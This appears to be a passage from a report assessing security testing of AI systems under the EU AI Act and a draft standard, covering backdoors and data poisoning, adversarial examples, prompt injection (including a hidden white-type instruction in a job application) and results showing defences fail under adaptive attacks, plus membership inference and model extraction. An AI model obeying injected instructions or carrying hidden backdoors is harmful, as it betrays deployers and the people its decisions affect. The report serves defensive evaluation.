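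A scanner can fail once attackers know how it works. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scan that examines a model's parameters without running the model. It recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but in none of the 16 that an attacker had designed to avoid it, and those 16 were no less effective as a result. Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an attack designed against their own method and could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is encouraging, though other attackers may find a better approach.

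### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even better scanners will not catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that whoever trains a model can sometimes hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. In their setting, a customer pays a dishonest supplier to train a model. The supplier keeps a secret key and can use it to change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

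One of their constructions works for any model, but hides the backdoor only from people limited to submitting inputs and seeing outputs. The supplier adds a mechanism that checks whether the small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes the output if they do. Nobody can feasibly forge such a signature without the key, so a tester could submit millions of inputs without finding one on which the altered model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. However, a tester who could read the parameters might notice the added mechanism.

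The other construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method in which a computer draws many random numbers, uses them to transform the inputs, and then learns how much weight to give each result. The dishonest supplier trains correctly on the agreed data but draws the random numbers from a specially prepared distribution. Without the key, a tester could distinguish them from ordinary random numbers only by efficiently solving continuous learning with errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar proof for simple neural networks with one hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

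A modern face-identification model has many layers, and all its parameters change during training, so it is unlike either of these simple model types. The theorem therefore does not prove that a supplier could hide a backdoor in such a model from full inspection. But if the hardness assumptions hold, it rules out a general test that works for every kind of model. The signature construction does apply to modern models, and it shows that testing inputs and outputs is not enough to detect a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this backdoor can survive further training, so fine-tuning is not a dependable remedy.

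An attacker who can only contribute training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For the attack to work, the model has to learn the rule from those examples through ordinary training, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it the same way. In experiments with three published types of attack, the defender reconstructed the rule with 80 to 88 per cent accuracy, close to the 79 to 90 per cent the attacker achieved.

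To use Kaneko's result, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. The face-identification company would need photographs with the right glasses, labelled as triggers, before it could learn that the glasses were the trigger. The result is therefore most useful after an incident, when the police have footage of people who escaped a match, and much less useful to a company that is about to sell its first system and has no reason to suspect glasses.

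### Testing for poisoning and controlling the supply chain

Clause 11.4 of the draft is headed "Poisoning resistance testing", but only buyers can read its text. The company could run a test that would fit this heading by poisoning copies of its own training data. For example, it could add 100 photographs doctored with a trigger to each of ten copies, run its usual data checks, train a model on each copy and count how many models react to the trigger. If two do, the checks and training stopped this attack in eight cases out of ten. The test gives some evidence of how well the process resists that kind of poison, but it cannot show whether somebody has already poisoned the model that the company intends to sell.

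A company can scan the finished model for backdoors. If the scan finds a working trigger, the company has strong evidence of a backdoor and can withdraw the model. If it finds nothing, the model may still contain a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect.

The company could inspect a random sample of its training images. If it picks 30,000 of the 1,000,000 images, there is a 95 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one of the 100 doctored photographs. But an inspector would still have to recognise it, and a single photograph of somebody in unusual glasses with the wrong name could easily pass for an ordinary labelling mistake. The company also cannot inspect a component's training data if the supplier will not share it.

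Supply chain records provide evidence that no test of the model can. The company can record who supplied each of its own images and who could edit it, and store a digital fingerprint of each image on arrival so that later changes can be detected. For a component, the company needs to know who trained it, on what data and with what software. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post, and Hu and colleagues conclude that an agent's security model should include the origin of pre-training data.

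A signature on the component's file would not protect the company from a dishonest supplier, who can sign a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger check, in which the supplier proves mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly. The customer would have to provide the random numbers or verify how the supplier drew them, since the supplier could otherwise use them to hide a backdoor. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The check also works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure, and many companies download a component because they lack the expertise to train one.

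Supply-chain evidence also has gaps. A careful record of training data does not help if the employee who keeps it is the attacker, and a supplier that collects text or pictures from the open web may not know who made them. This evidence is still a stronger safeguard than testing a component for hidden reactions, which the draft's third principle might allow as a substitute. A company whose supplier refuses to share its training data would be better protected by a supplier willing to document the component's training.

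## Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An adversarial example changes the input to a finished model, not the model's training. Researchers can attack the model to find an upper limit on its robustness to such inputs, or use a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee, to find a lower limit. For photographs, the guarantees cover only changes much smaller than the change made by wearing patterned glasses. Text has no natural measure of the size of a change, so prompt injection is even harder to rule out.

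### The attack as a mathematical problem

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. The attacker does the reverse, keeping the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to increase the error. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express this as a search for the most harmful permitted change. With a limit on the size of the change, the attacker tries to find:

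max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

In the face-identification example, the symbols mean:

- x is the original input, a camera image stored as a long list of brightness values.
- y is the correct answer, the wanted person's entry on the watchlist.
- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from y.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change, a list of amounts to add to the brightness values.
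- ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed.

The size of a change to an input can be measured in several ways. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and an attacker changes 100 values by 0.1 each, the maximum norm is 0.1 and the Euclidean norm is 1. A model that resists every change within a limit on one norm can still fail against changes within a limit on the other.

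*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an attack untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong answer and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. A wanted person trying to avoid a match needs only an untargeted attack, while somebody who wants the police to stop a particular innocent person needs a targeted one.

Most attacks on images repeatedly calculate which small changes would increase the model's loss and make them, keeping the total change within a set limit. The best-known defence, adversarial training, runs such an attack during training and teaches the model the correct answers for the altered images. This makes the model more resistant to the kind of change it trained on, but it may remain weak against others.

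### What the attacker knows

How easily an attacker can solve this problem depends on their access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access. With full (white-box) access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate the effect of any change directly. At the other two levels, both black-box, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers, either with or without the model's scores.

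An intruder who has copied the face-identification model has full access to it, and a police officer with a login sees its similarity scores. A wanted person who walks past a camera sees none of its output, but can still prepare adversarial examples on a similar model, because examples made for one model often work on others.

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, tested how well such attacks carry over to commercial systems. Using only publicly available models, they altered photographs of ten public figures to make each person resemble each of the other nine. No brightness value changed by more than 8 of the 255 levels. They then asked four commercial or openly released models, including Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the people in the 90 altered images.

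The models failed to name the true person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, and named the person the attackers had chosen in 22 to 54 per cent. Zhang and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people. The tested models are general-purpose, so a specialised face-identification system might do better or worse. But the attack used techniques that are about ten years old, and a real attacker could try several versions of an image and use the most effective one.

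Attacks are weaker when the attacker knows less about the model. Mądry and colleagues trained a model on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on images altered by an attacker. It classified 46 per cent of them correctly when the attacker had full access to the model, and more than 64 per cent when the attacker had to prepare the alterations using another model. A provider that tests only against attackers with little knowledge will therefore get a better result for the same system.

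The draft standard has a heading for this choice, "Attacker knowledge assumptions" (11.5.4). *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from ETSI, the third European standards body, divides attack-based tests into those that need full knowledge of the system and those that need none. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works, since secrets leak. This assumption is especially sensible for the face-identification company if it downloaded its component from a public website, because attackers can download it too. Testing only with full knowledge could exaggerate the risk to a well-guarded model, so a provider might reasonably report results from both kinds of test.

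### What attack-based tests can prove

Suppose the face-identification system correctly matches 100 test images, and the company's testers search for a change of limited size to each image that causes an error. They find one for 30 images. The system's robust accuracy, the share of images on which it withstands every change within that limit, is then at most 70 per cent. It could be much lower, because a better attack might succeed on some of the other 70. If a certified defence guarantees the answer for 45 of those 70 images, robust accuracy is between 45 and 70 per cent, because nobody knows whether an attack could succeed on the remaining 25.

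ETSI defines a passed security test as one that has detected no vulnerability. A pass is limited as evidence because it depends on the tester's skill and effort, and designers have often attacked their own defences less effectively than outsiders later did.

A convincing test of a defence needs an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. The paper examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made it difficult to calculate which changes to an input increase the loss, so standard attacks failed even though the models were still vulnerable. Under attacks that worked around this obstacle, six of the seven had accuracies between 0 and 9 per cent, and the seventh had 55 per cent,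 according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). Four of these figures are for defences tested without the adversarial training that their designers had proposed adding.

Designers responded by testing their defences more thoroughly. By 2020 nearly all of them used adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they examined. Many designers had reused an attack adapted to a different defence. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defences. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

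Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in defences for language models. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Their own attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. The results for six of them were:

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
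|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text so that the model pays more attention to it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist known prompt injections | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist known jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate model to screen inputs | 71% |
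| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

On a fixed set of older attacks, attack success rates had been as low as 1 per cent against the first two defences and 2 per cent against MetaSecAlign. A standard that listed particular attacks for providers to run could produce equally reassuring figures.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power. Many real attackers have less time and skill, so the results don't mean that nine in ten everyday attempts would succeed. The researchers consider screening models useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, but only as part of a broader defence. The stronger attacker they assumed is more relevant to a police system, whose opponents may be highly motivated.

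### Current results on standard benchmarks

Robustness to small changes in images has improved, though slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust models had these accuracies:

| Benchmark | Largest change to any brightness value | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
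|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8 of 255 levels | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8 of 255 levels | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4 of 255 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Even the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard misclassifies about a quarter of the images when they are changed in ways people would hardly notice. The newest model listed dates from 2024.

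The accuracies under attack are upper limits, because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence. Changing the attack can noticeably change the result. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), one ImageNet classifier was right on 48.4 per cent of images under a common single attack and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, with the same limit on how much each image could be changed. A provider that reported only the first figure would overstate the classifier's robustness by six percentage points.

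Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. A similar loss in the face-identification system would mean more missed or false matches even when nobody is attacking it. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy as well as cybersecurity, so the company would have to decide how many extra mistakes are acceptable in return for better resistance to attacks.

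### A guarantee from random noise

Certified defences avoid the race between attackers and defenders, within a stated limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analyses a method that works with any classifier, however large. The method makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. This resembles the voting defence against data poisoning, except that all the votes come from a single model.

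The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. A small change to the original image shifts the collection of noisy copies only slightly, so the new collection overlaps heavily with the old one. The model's answers across the collection therefore cannot change much, regardless of how the model works internally.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the most common answer stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below:

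R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

R is the certified radius, and σ (sigma) is the strength of the noise, measured as its standard deviation. The model gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 0.99 becomes 2.33, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.01 becomes −2.33.

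Suppose the company uses noise of 0.5, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The model gives the right watchlist entry for 99 per cent of the noisy copies and the same wrong entry for the other 1 per cent. The radius is then:

R = (0.5 / 2) × (2.33 + 2.33) = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

With a change of size 1.0, any model consistent with these probabilities would give the right answer for at least 63 per cent of the copies. At 1.16 that minimum falls to half, and the guarantee ends.

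This radius is small for a whole photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. If an attacker spreads a change of size 1.16 evenly over all of them, each value changes by 1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three-quarters of one of the 255 levels. The attacker can also concentrate the change on fewer values. Cohen and colleagues calculate that a change of size 1.0 could alter ten values by 80 levels each, or 1,000 values by 8.

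A printed patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5 per cent of the image and contains 7,500 values. If it changes each value by half the brightness range, the size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500 ≈ 43, or 37 times the certified radius. The company cannot solve this by adding more noise. To certify a change of 43 with the same probabilities, it would need noise with a standard deviation more than 18 times the brightness range, which would hide the face completely.

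The guarantee is only a lower limit, so the patch may still fail to fool the system. But Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone, so a stronger guarantee would need more information about the model or a different method.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was correct with a certified radius of at least 1.0 for 37 per cent of images, and correct with or without a guarantee for 57 per cent. For a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12 per cent. A better underlying model would improve these 2019 results, but the formula for the radius would stay the same.

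The 37 per cent figure and the leaderboard's 62.12 per cent come from different models and concern different attacks, so they should not be read as lower and upper limits on the same quantity. The leaderboard allows a change of four levels to every value, which on a 224 by 224 image has a Euclidean size of about 6, well beyond the radius of 1.0.

Certifying one ImageNet image with this method took 110 seconds and 100,000 noisy copies, and the guarantee is only statistical, with 99.9 per cent confidence in these experiments. Classifying an image without certifying it is much faster, because 100 copies can be enough, but the system then declines to answer if the vote is too close. An attacker can make the vote too close with a change just inside the certified radius. If the face-identification system treated a close vote as "no match", the wanted person would escape even though the guarantee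 still held. The company could prevent this by sending such cases to an officer.

### Patches, disguises and the draft's definition

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation compared to a typical or expected input" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. This definition fits the mathematical research well. However, Article 15(5) refers only to inputs designed to make the model err, and neither it nor the draft's scope clause limits how far those inputs can differ from typical ones.

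The draft separately defines model evasion as an attack in which the attacker can alter the system's correct behaviour "on specific input or classes of inputs". This definition has no size limit either. The two definitions give different results for several realistic attacks:

| Attack | Small perturbation? | Model evasion? |
|---|---|---|
| An image with every brightness value changed by at most 8 levels | Yes | Yes |
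| A printed patch on 5 per cent of the image | Small in area, but large in brightness | Yes |
| Thick glasses and a false beard | Probably not | Yes, if a person could still recognise the wearer |
| An instruction hidden in a job application | No agreed measure | Yes |

An attacker usually has no reason to keep a change small. As Zhang and colleagues point out, stickers and other conspicuous inputs often work as well as invisible changes. Invisibility matters when somebody will look at the image, such as when a police officer doctors a photograph that a colleague will check. A wanted person on a busy street only needs to avoid attracting attention, and patterned glasses may be enough for that.

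Clause 10.3, on protective measures, is titled "Adversarial attacks or model evasion", so it should cover patches and disguises. The corresponding test clause, 11.5, is titled only "Adversarial testing", and a note to the definitions connects adversarial attacks with adversarial examples. A provider could therefore argue that it has to test only small perturbations. The face-identification company might then report excellent results for changes of 8 levels without testing the system on a volunteer wearing a pair of glasses. Clause 11.5.2, on identifying relevant attacks, would be a good place to rule out this interpretation.

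Without the word "small", the criterion would also cover a burglar who prevents a match by wearing a balaclava, even though no model can identify a face that the camera cannot see. A more useful criterion would be whether a careful person could still identify the face in the image. If so, the model has made a mistake that an attacker caused, however large the change. Mądry and colleagues similarly choose permitted changes that preserve how an image looks to people, though they acknowledge that a simple numerical limit captures this only roughly.

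### Prompt injection

Attackers can make systems that use language models fail by putting instructions in the input. The draft defines two forms of this attack, both intended to make the system behave contrary to its intended use. In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the instructions while interacting with the system. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places them in material that the system will process later, such as a document or web page.

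Recruitment software is a plausible high-risk example. An employer might use a language model to rank job applications, and an applicant might add a sentence in white type telling the model to put them first. This would be indirect injection, because the model would receive the instruction with the rest of the application, though people reading the page would not see it. If a recruiter typed the same instruction into the system to favour a friend, it would be direct injection. The draft's definition does not require the attacker to be an outsider, which supports the broad reading of "unauthorised third parties" in Article 15(5).

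The Act does not mention prompt injection, but prompt injection probably counts as an input designed to make the model make a mistake. A provider might object that a model that follows an instruction has done what its developers trained it to do. The test in the draft is whether the behaviour is contrary to the system's intended use, which avoids this dispute.

Injection has no natural size limit because the number of altered words is a poor measure of their effect. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while adding a page of small talk may change nothing. The applicant also writes the whole document, so there is no original to measure changes against. In the formula, δ would have no obvious size and ε no obvious value. If a standard required resistance to any 20 added words, an attacker could add more.

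A certified radius like the one for images would therefore mean little for text, and attack-based testing is also harder. An image's brightness values can be changed gradually, so a computer can work towards a successful attack step by step. Nasr and colleagues found that methods based on this idea are still unreliable for text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat the defences. On a selection of the tasks, their automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. A provider that relies on automated tests alone could miss many working attacks.

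Filtering out suspicious text is difficult because a successful injection can look like ordinary business correspondence. Some attacks in the experiments presented the harmful action as a routine step needed to finish the user's task. A filter strict enough to catch these would also block many legitimate documents.

Defences against prompt injection do not necessarily protect against altered images. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model that misreads an adversarial image still follows all its instructions and safety rules, but applies them to content the image does not contain. Training the model to ignore suspicious instructions would therefore not help. A recruitment system that reads scanned applications would need protection against both kinds of attack.

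The employer can also limit the damage from a successful injection by using the software only to suggest a reading order and having a recruiter read every application. The applicant who hid the sentence then gains little more than an early reading. But if the software sends rejections by itself, other people could miss out on a job because of the hidden sentence, without anyone at the company noticing.

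## Confidentiality attacks and model flaws

A confidentiality attack extracts information from an AI system while the system keeps working normally. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, can limit what any such attack reveals about a person in the training data. But it reduces accuracy and does not protect the watchlist or the model itself. "Model flaws", the last item in Article 15(5), are harder to test for because the term has no agreed definition.

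### What each attack recovers

CEN-CENELEC's draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises the confidentiality of an AI system, for instance by extracting, inferring or reconstructing sensitive information. The information can concern training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour, such as the hidden instructions given to a language model. There are four main kinds of attack:

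| Attack | What the attacker learns | Usual access | Face-identification example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular example was in the training data | Outputs for chosen inputs | Whether somebody's photographs trained the model |
| Model inversion | General features of a group in the training data | Outputs or parameters | A rough likeness of one person in the training data |
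| Training-data extraction | Individual training examples | Outputs, mainly of models that generate text or images | Unlikely, because the system outputs scores and no pictures |
| Model extraction | Parameters, or a copy that behaves similarly | Outputs for many chosen inputs | A copy on which to design patterned glasses |

The watchlist is neither training data nor part of the model. The words "for instance" in the draft's definition allow it to cover the watchlist, but a provider could read the examples as the full list. Naming reference databases in the definition would prevent this.

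### Membership inference and false alarms

Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. High confidence alone proves little, though, because some images are easy for any model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, dealt with this by judging each image separately. Their attack, LiRA, works in three steps:

1. The attacker trains many models of their own, half of them with the image in question and half without it.
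2. For each model, the attacker records its confidence p in the correct label and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)). The attacker then fits one bell curve to the results from models that trained on the image and another to the rest.
3. The attacker queries the target model and calculates which curve its result fits better. If the first curve fits much better, the attacker concludes that the image was in the training data.

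With 256 such models, LiRA gave these results on CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with two older attacks:

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The last column shows the true-positive rate, which is the share of training examples the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 other examples. LiRA identified 27.6 per cent of training examples on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 per cent on WikiText-103, a text dataset.

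Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack because it counts lucky guesses. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously violates anyone's privacy. Among real attacks, the one by Yeom and colleagues is right more often than the one by Long and colleagues, but it cannot confidently identify a single member.

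False positives matter even more when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are in the training data. An attack that performed as well as LiRA did on CIFAR-10 would correctly flag 84 of them and wrongly flag 99 others. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, it would wrongly flag 9,900, so a positive result would be very weak evidence that a person was in the training data.

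More recent work suggests that well-trained models leak less than the 2021 figures imply. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 attack and identified 10.3 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate. Standard techniques against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples too closely, reduced this to 2.7 per cent. Also starting from a pre-trained model reduced it to 0.5 per cent. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 93.6 to 97.0 per cent. These results are for only one attack, and a better one might identify more members.

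Large language models are also difficult targets. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models with up to 1 billion parameters to run LiRA. They measured the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. Under ordinary training conditions, this chance never reached 70 per cent. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the figure from 62 to 74 per cent. Like average accuracy, this measure can be low even when the attack identifies a few people with confidence.

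Face-recognition models need a different attack because they output a list of numbers, not a confidence score for a label. Training makes the lists for photographs of the same person more alike, so an attacker can submit several photographs of someone and check how closely the lists agree. Close agreement suggests that the person was in the training data. Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, measured this signal in 180 models. The signal weakened steadily as the number of people in the training data grew. It looked misleadingly strong when they compared training faces with faces from other datasets, which differed in pose, age or image quality. A provider should therefore compare people in its training data with people from the same source whom it left out of training.

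### Extracting data and copying models

Training-data extraction is a more obvious breach, because the attacker obtains the content itself. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested fourteen books on four commercial language models and extracted the most text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced text without a jailbreak. Newer models have replaced these, and fourteen books are too few to estimate how much a model has memorised overall.

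Developers can test for extraction more systematically because they have the training data. Google tested *VaultGemma* (2025), a language model it trained with differential privacy, using about 1 million samples of the training text. It gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each sample and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. Google found no memorised text, even when it allowed small differences. All the earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, had memorised some.

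A model that does well in membership inference tests may still be vulnerable to extraction. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between results for the two attacks in their language models. The draft has a single heading for "Confidentiality testing" (11.6), so the text under it should require a separate test for each relevant attack.

An attacker can extract a model by submitting many inputs, recording the outputs and training another model to reproduce them. Sometimes the attacker can also calculate parameters directly. Suppose a language model's last step multiplies 1,000 internal numbers by a fixed table of parameters to produce scores for 50,000 words. Every list of scores is then a combination of the same 1,000 underlying lists. An attacker who collects slightly more than 1,000 complete lists can work out how many internal numbers there are and recover the table, up to a change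 of coordinates. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) cites work in which researchers stole part of a commercial language model.

The face-identification company could make copying harder by limiting the number of queries and showing only "match" or "no match". The second measure would also hide the similarity scores that reveal who is on the watchlist. But officers may need those scores to judge whether a match is reliable.

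### The guarantee from differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect the finished model. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps each example's influence on each parameter update and then adds random noise. Two numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), describe the resulting guarantee, and smaller values mean more privacy.

Consider two training datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain example. For any set of possible models, the probability that training produces one of them from the first dataset is at most e^ε times the probability from the second, plus δ. Now take the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this example was in the training data". With the example included, the probability of this answer is the true-positive rate. Without it, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore:

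true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and with a negligible δ, an ε of 2 limits an attack's true-positive rate to 7.39 × 0.1 ≈ 0.74 per cent. An ε of 8 gives a limit of 2,981 × 0.1 ≈ 298 per cent, which has no effect because a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The guarantee holds whatever method the attacker uses, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) explains that such limits apply to reconstructing a training record as well as to membership inference. If an attacker could guess a record correctly 0.1 per cent of the time without the model, an ε of 2 keeps their success rate with the model below about 0.74 per cent.

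Gomez and colleagues also show that the simple formula can make DP-SGD look much worse than it is. The two numbers describe only one point on a curve, and software can calculate the rest. For one CIFAR-10 model with an ε of 8, a single number, μ = 1.57, describes almost the whole curve:

true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + μ)

As in the certified radius for images, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations, and Φ converts it back. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the limit is Φ(−3.09 + 1.57) ≈ 6.4 per cent. The model therefore has a guarantee, but the limit is not far below the 8.4 per cent that LiRA achieved against models without one. A standard should require the whole curve, or μ where it fits the curve well, because a threshold on ε alone could exclude a method that is private enough.

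### What privacy costs in accuracy

The noise that protects individual examples also makes it harder for a model to learn. Gomez and colleagues reproduce these accuracies for CIFAR-10:

| ε | Limit from the simple formula at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Accuracy, trained from scratch | Accuracy, pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 65.9% | 95.4% |
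| 4 | 5.5% | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | None | 81.4% | 96.7% |

The models that Jebreel and colleagues trained without differential privacy reached about 94 per cent from scratch and 97 per cent with pre-training. The designs differ, so the comparison is rough, but differential privacy at an ε of 2 appears to lower the result by 28 percentage points from scratch and by less than 2 with pre-training. However, the guarantee then covers only the later training, so the pre-training images remain unprotected.

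VaultGemma avoids this gap because its whole training was private, with an ε of at most 2. It answered 11.2 per cent of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, compared with 39.8 per cent for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of similar size. VaultGemma's team judges it similar in overall usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found VaultGemma less factually accurate than Gemma 3, with average scores of 43.2 and 51.9 per cent respectively on AI topics. Some of the difference may come from Gemma 3's newer training methods.

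### The people whose faces trained the system

Suppose the company's 1,000,000 training images show 50,000 people, with 20 images of each, and some are police custody photographs. Learning that someone is in the training data could then reveal that the police once arrested them.

If the company trains with an ε of 2 per person, an attacker who tests 100,000 people, including 1,000 from the training data, would correctly flag at most about 7 of the 1,000 on average, while wrongly flagging 99 others. Almost anyone flagged could therefore plausibly deny being in the training data.

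The 0.74 per cent limit holds only if ε applies per person. DP-SGD normally protects one example at a time, here one photograph. For somebody with two photographs, the factor e² applies twice, and the limit rises to about 5.5 per cent. With four photographs the factor is e⁸, and the simple formula no longer sets any limit. An ε of 2 per photograph would therefore guarantee very little protection for people with 20 photographs each. The company would have to cap each person's total influence on training, which would probably reduce accuracy further. VaultGemma's guarantee has a similar limitation, since it covers sequences of 1,024 tokens and treats repeated sequences as separate.

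The guarantee from the company's own private training also doesn't cover the people whose photographs trained the downloaded component, or the 5,000 people on the watchlist, whose entries the system compares with faces every time it runs. *ScoreShield* (2026) explains that protecting people in such a database requires a separate mechanism for releasing similarity scores. Simply adding noise to the scores reduces accuracy when the system must make very few false matches, as a police system should.

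An assessor should also check that the company implemented the method correctly. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) warn that mistakes in capping each training example's influence or adding noise are common and hard to detect. Their audit needs only two training runs, but the auditor must observe every update during training. The auditor attacks the model and compares the result with the promised limit. If an attack reliably finds 3 per cent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, ε must be at least ln(3 / 0.1) ≈ 3.4, so a claimed ε of 2 is false.

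Differential privacy is strong evidence of training-data confidentiality if the provider reports how strong the guarantee is, whom or what it protects, and which stages of training it covers. It does not prevent model extraction, because a model can keep every individual's data private and still be easy to copy.

### What counts as a model flaw

Article 15(5) lists "model flaws" after the named attacks, but a flaw is a property of a model, not an attack. Nolte and colleagues find no established counterpart to the term in machine learning. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake, but the attacks in Article 15(5) can succeed against a model that works as its developers intended.

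Nolte and colleagues propose reading "model flaws" as flaws that enable the exploitation of AI-specific vulnerabilities. This reading fits the purpose of the paragraph and excludes harmless bugs, but it is hard to use as a test because it does not explain what makes something a flaw. If every exploitable weakness counts, a model's sensitivity to patterned glasses is a flaw, and the category overlaps with adversarial examples. Limiting the category to coding mistakes would exclude most weaknesses that a model learns from its data. Nolte and colleagues therefore ask for a clearer definition in standards and Commission guidelines.

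The draft standard covers measures against model flaws in clause 10.5, but the corresponding test clause, 11.7, is titled "Model or algorithm exploitation testing". The wording could mean that testers have to exploit a flaw before it counts. It could also extend the tests to algorithms outside the model, such as the software that crops faces from each frame.

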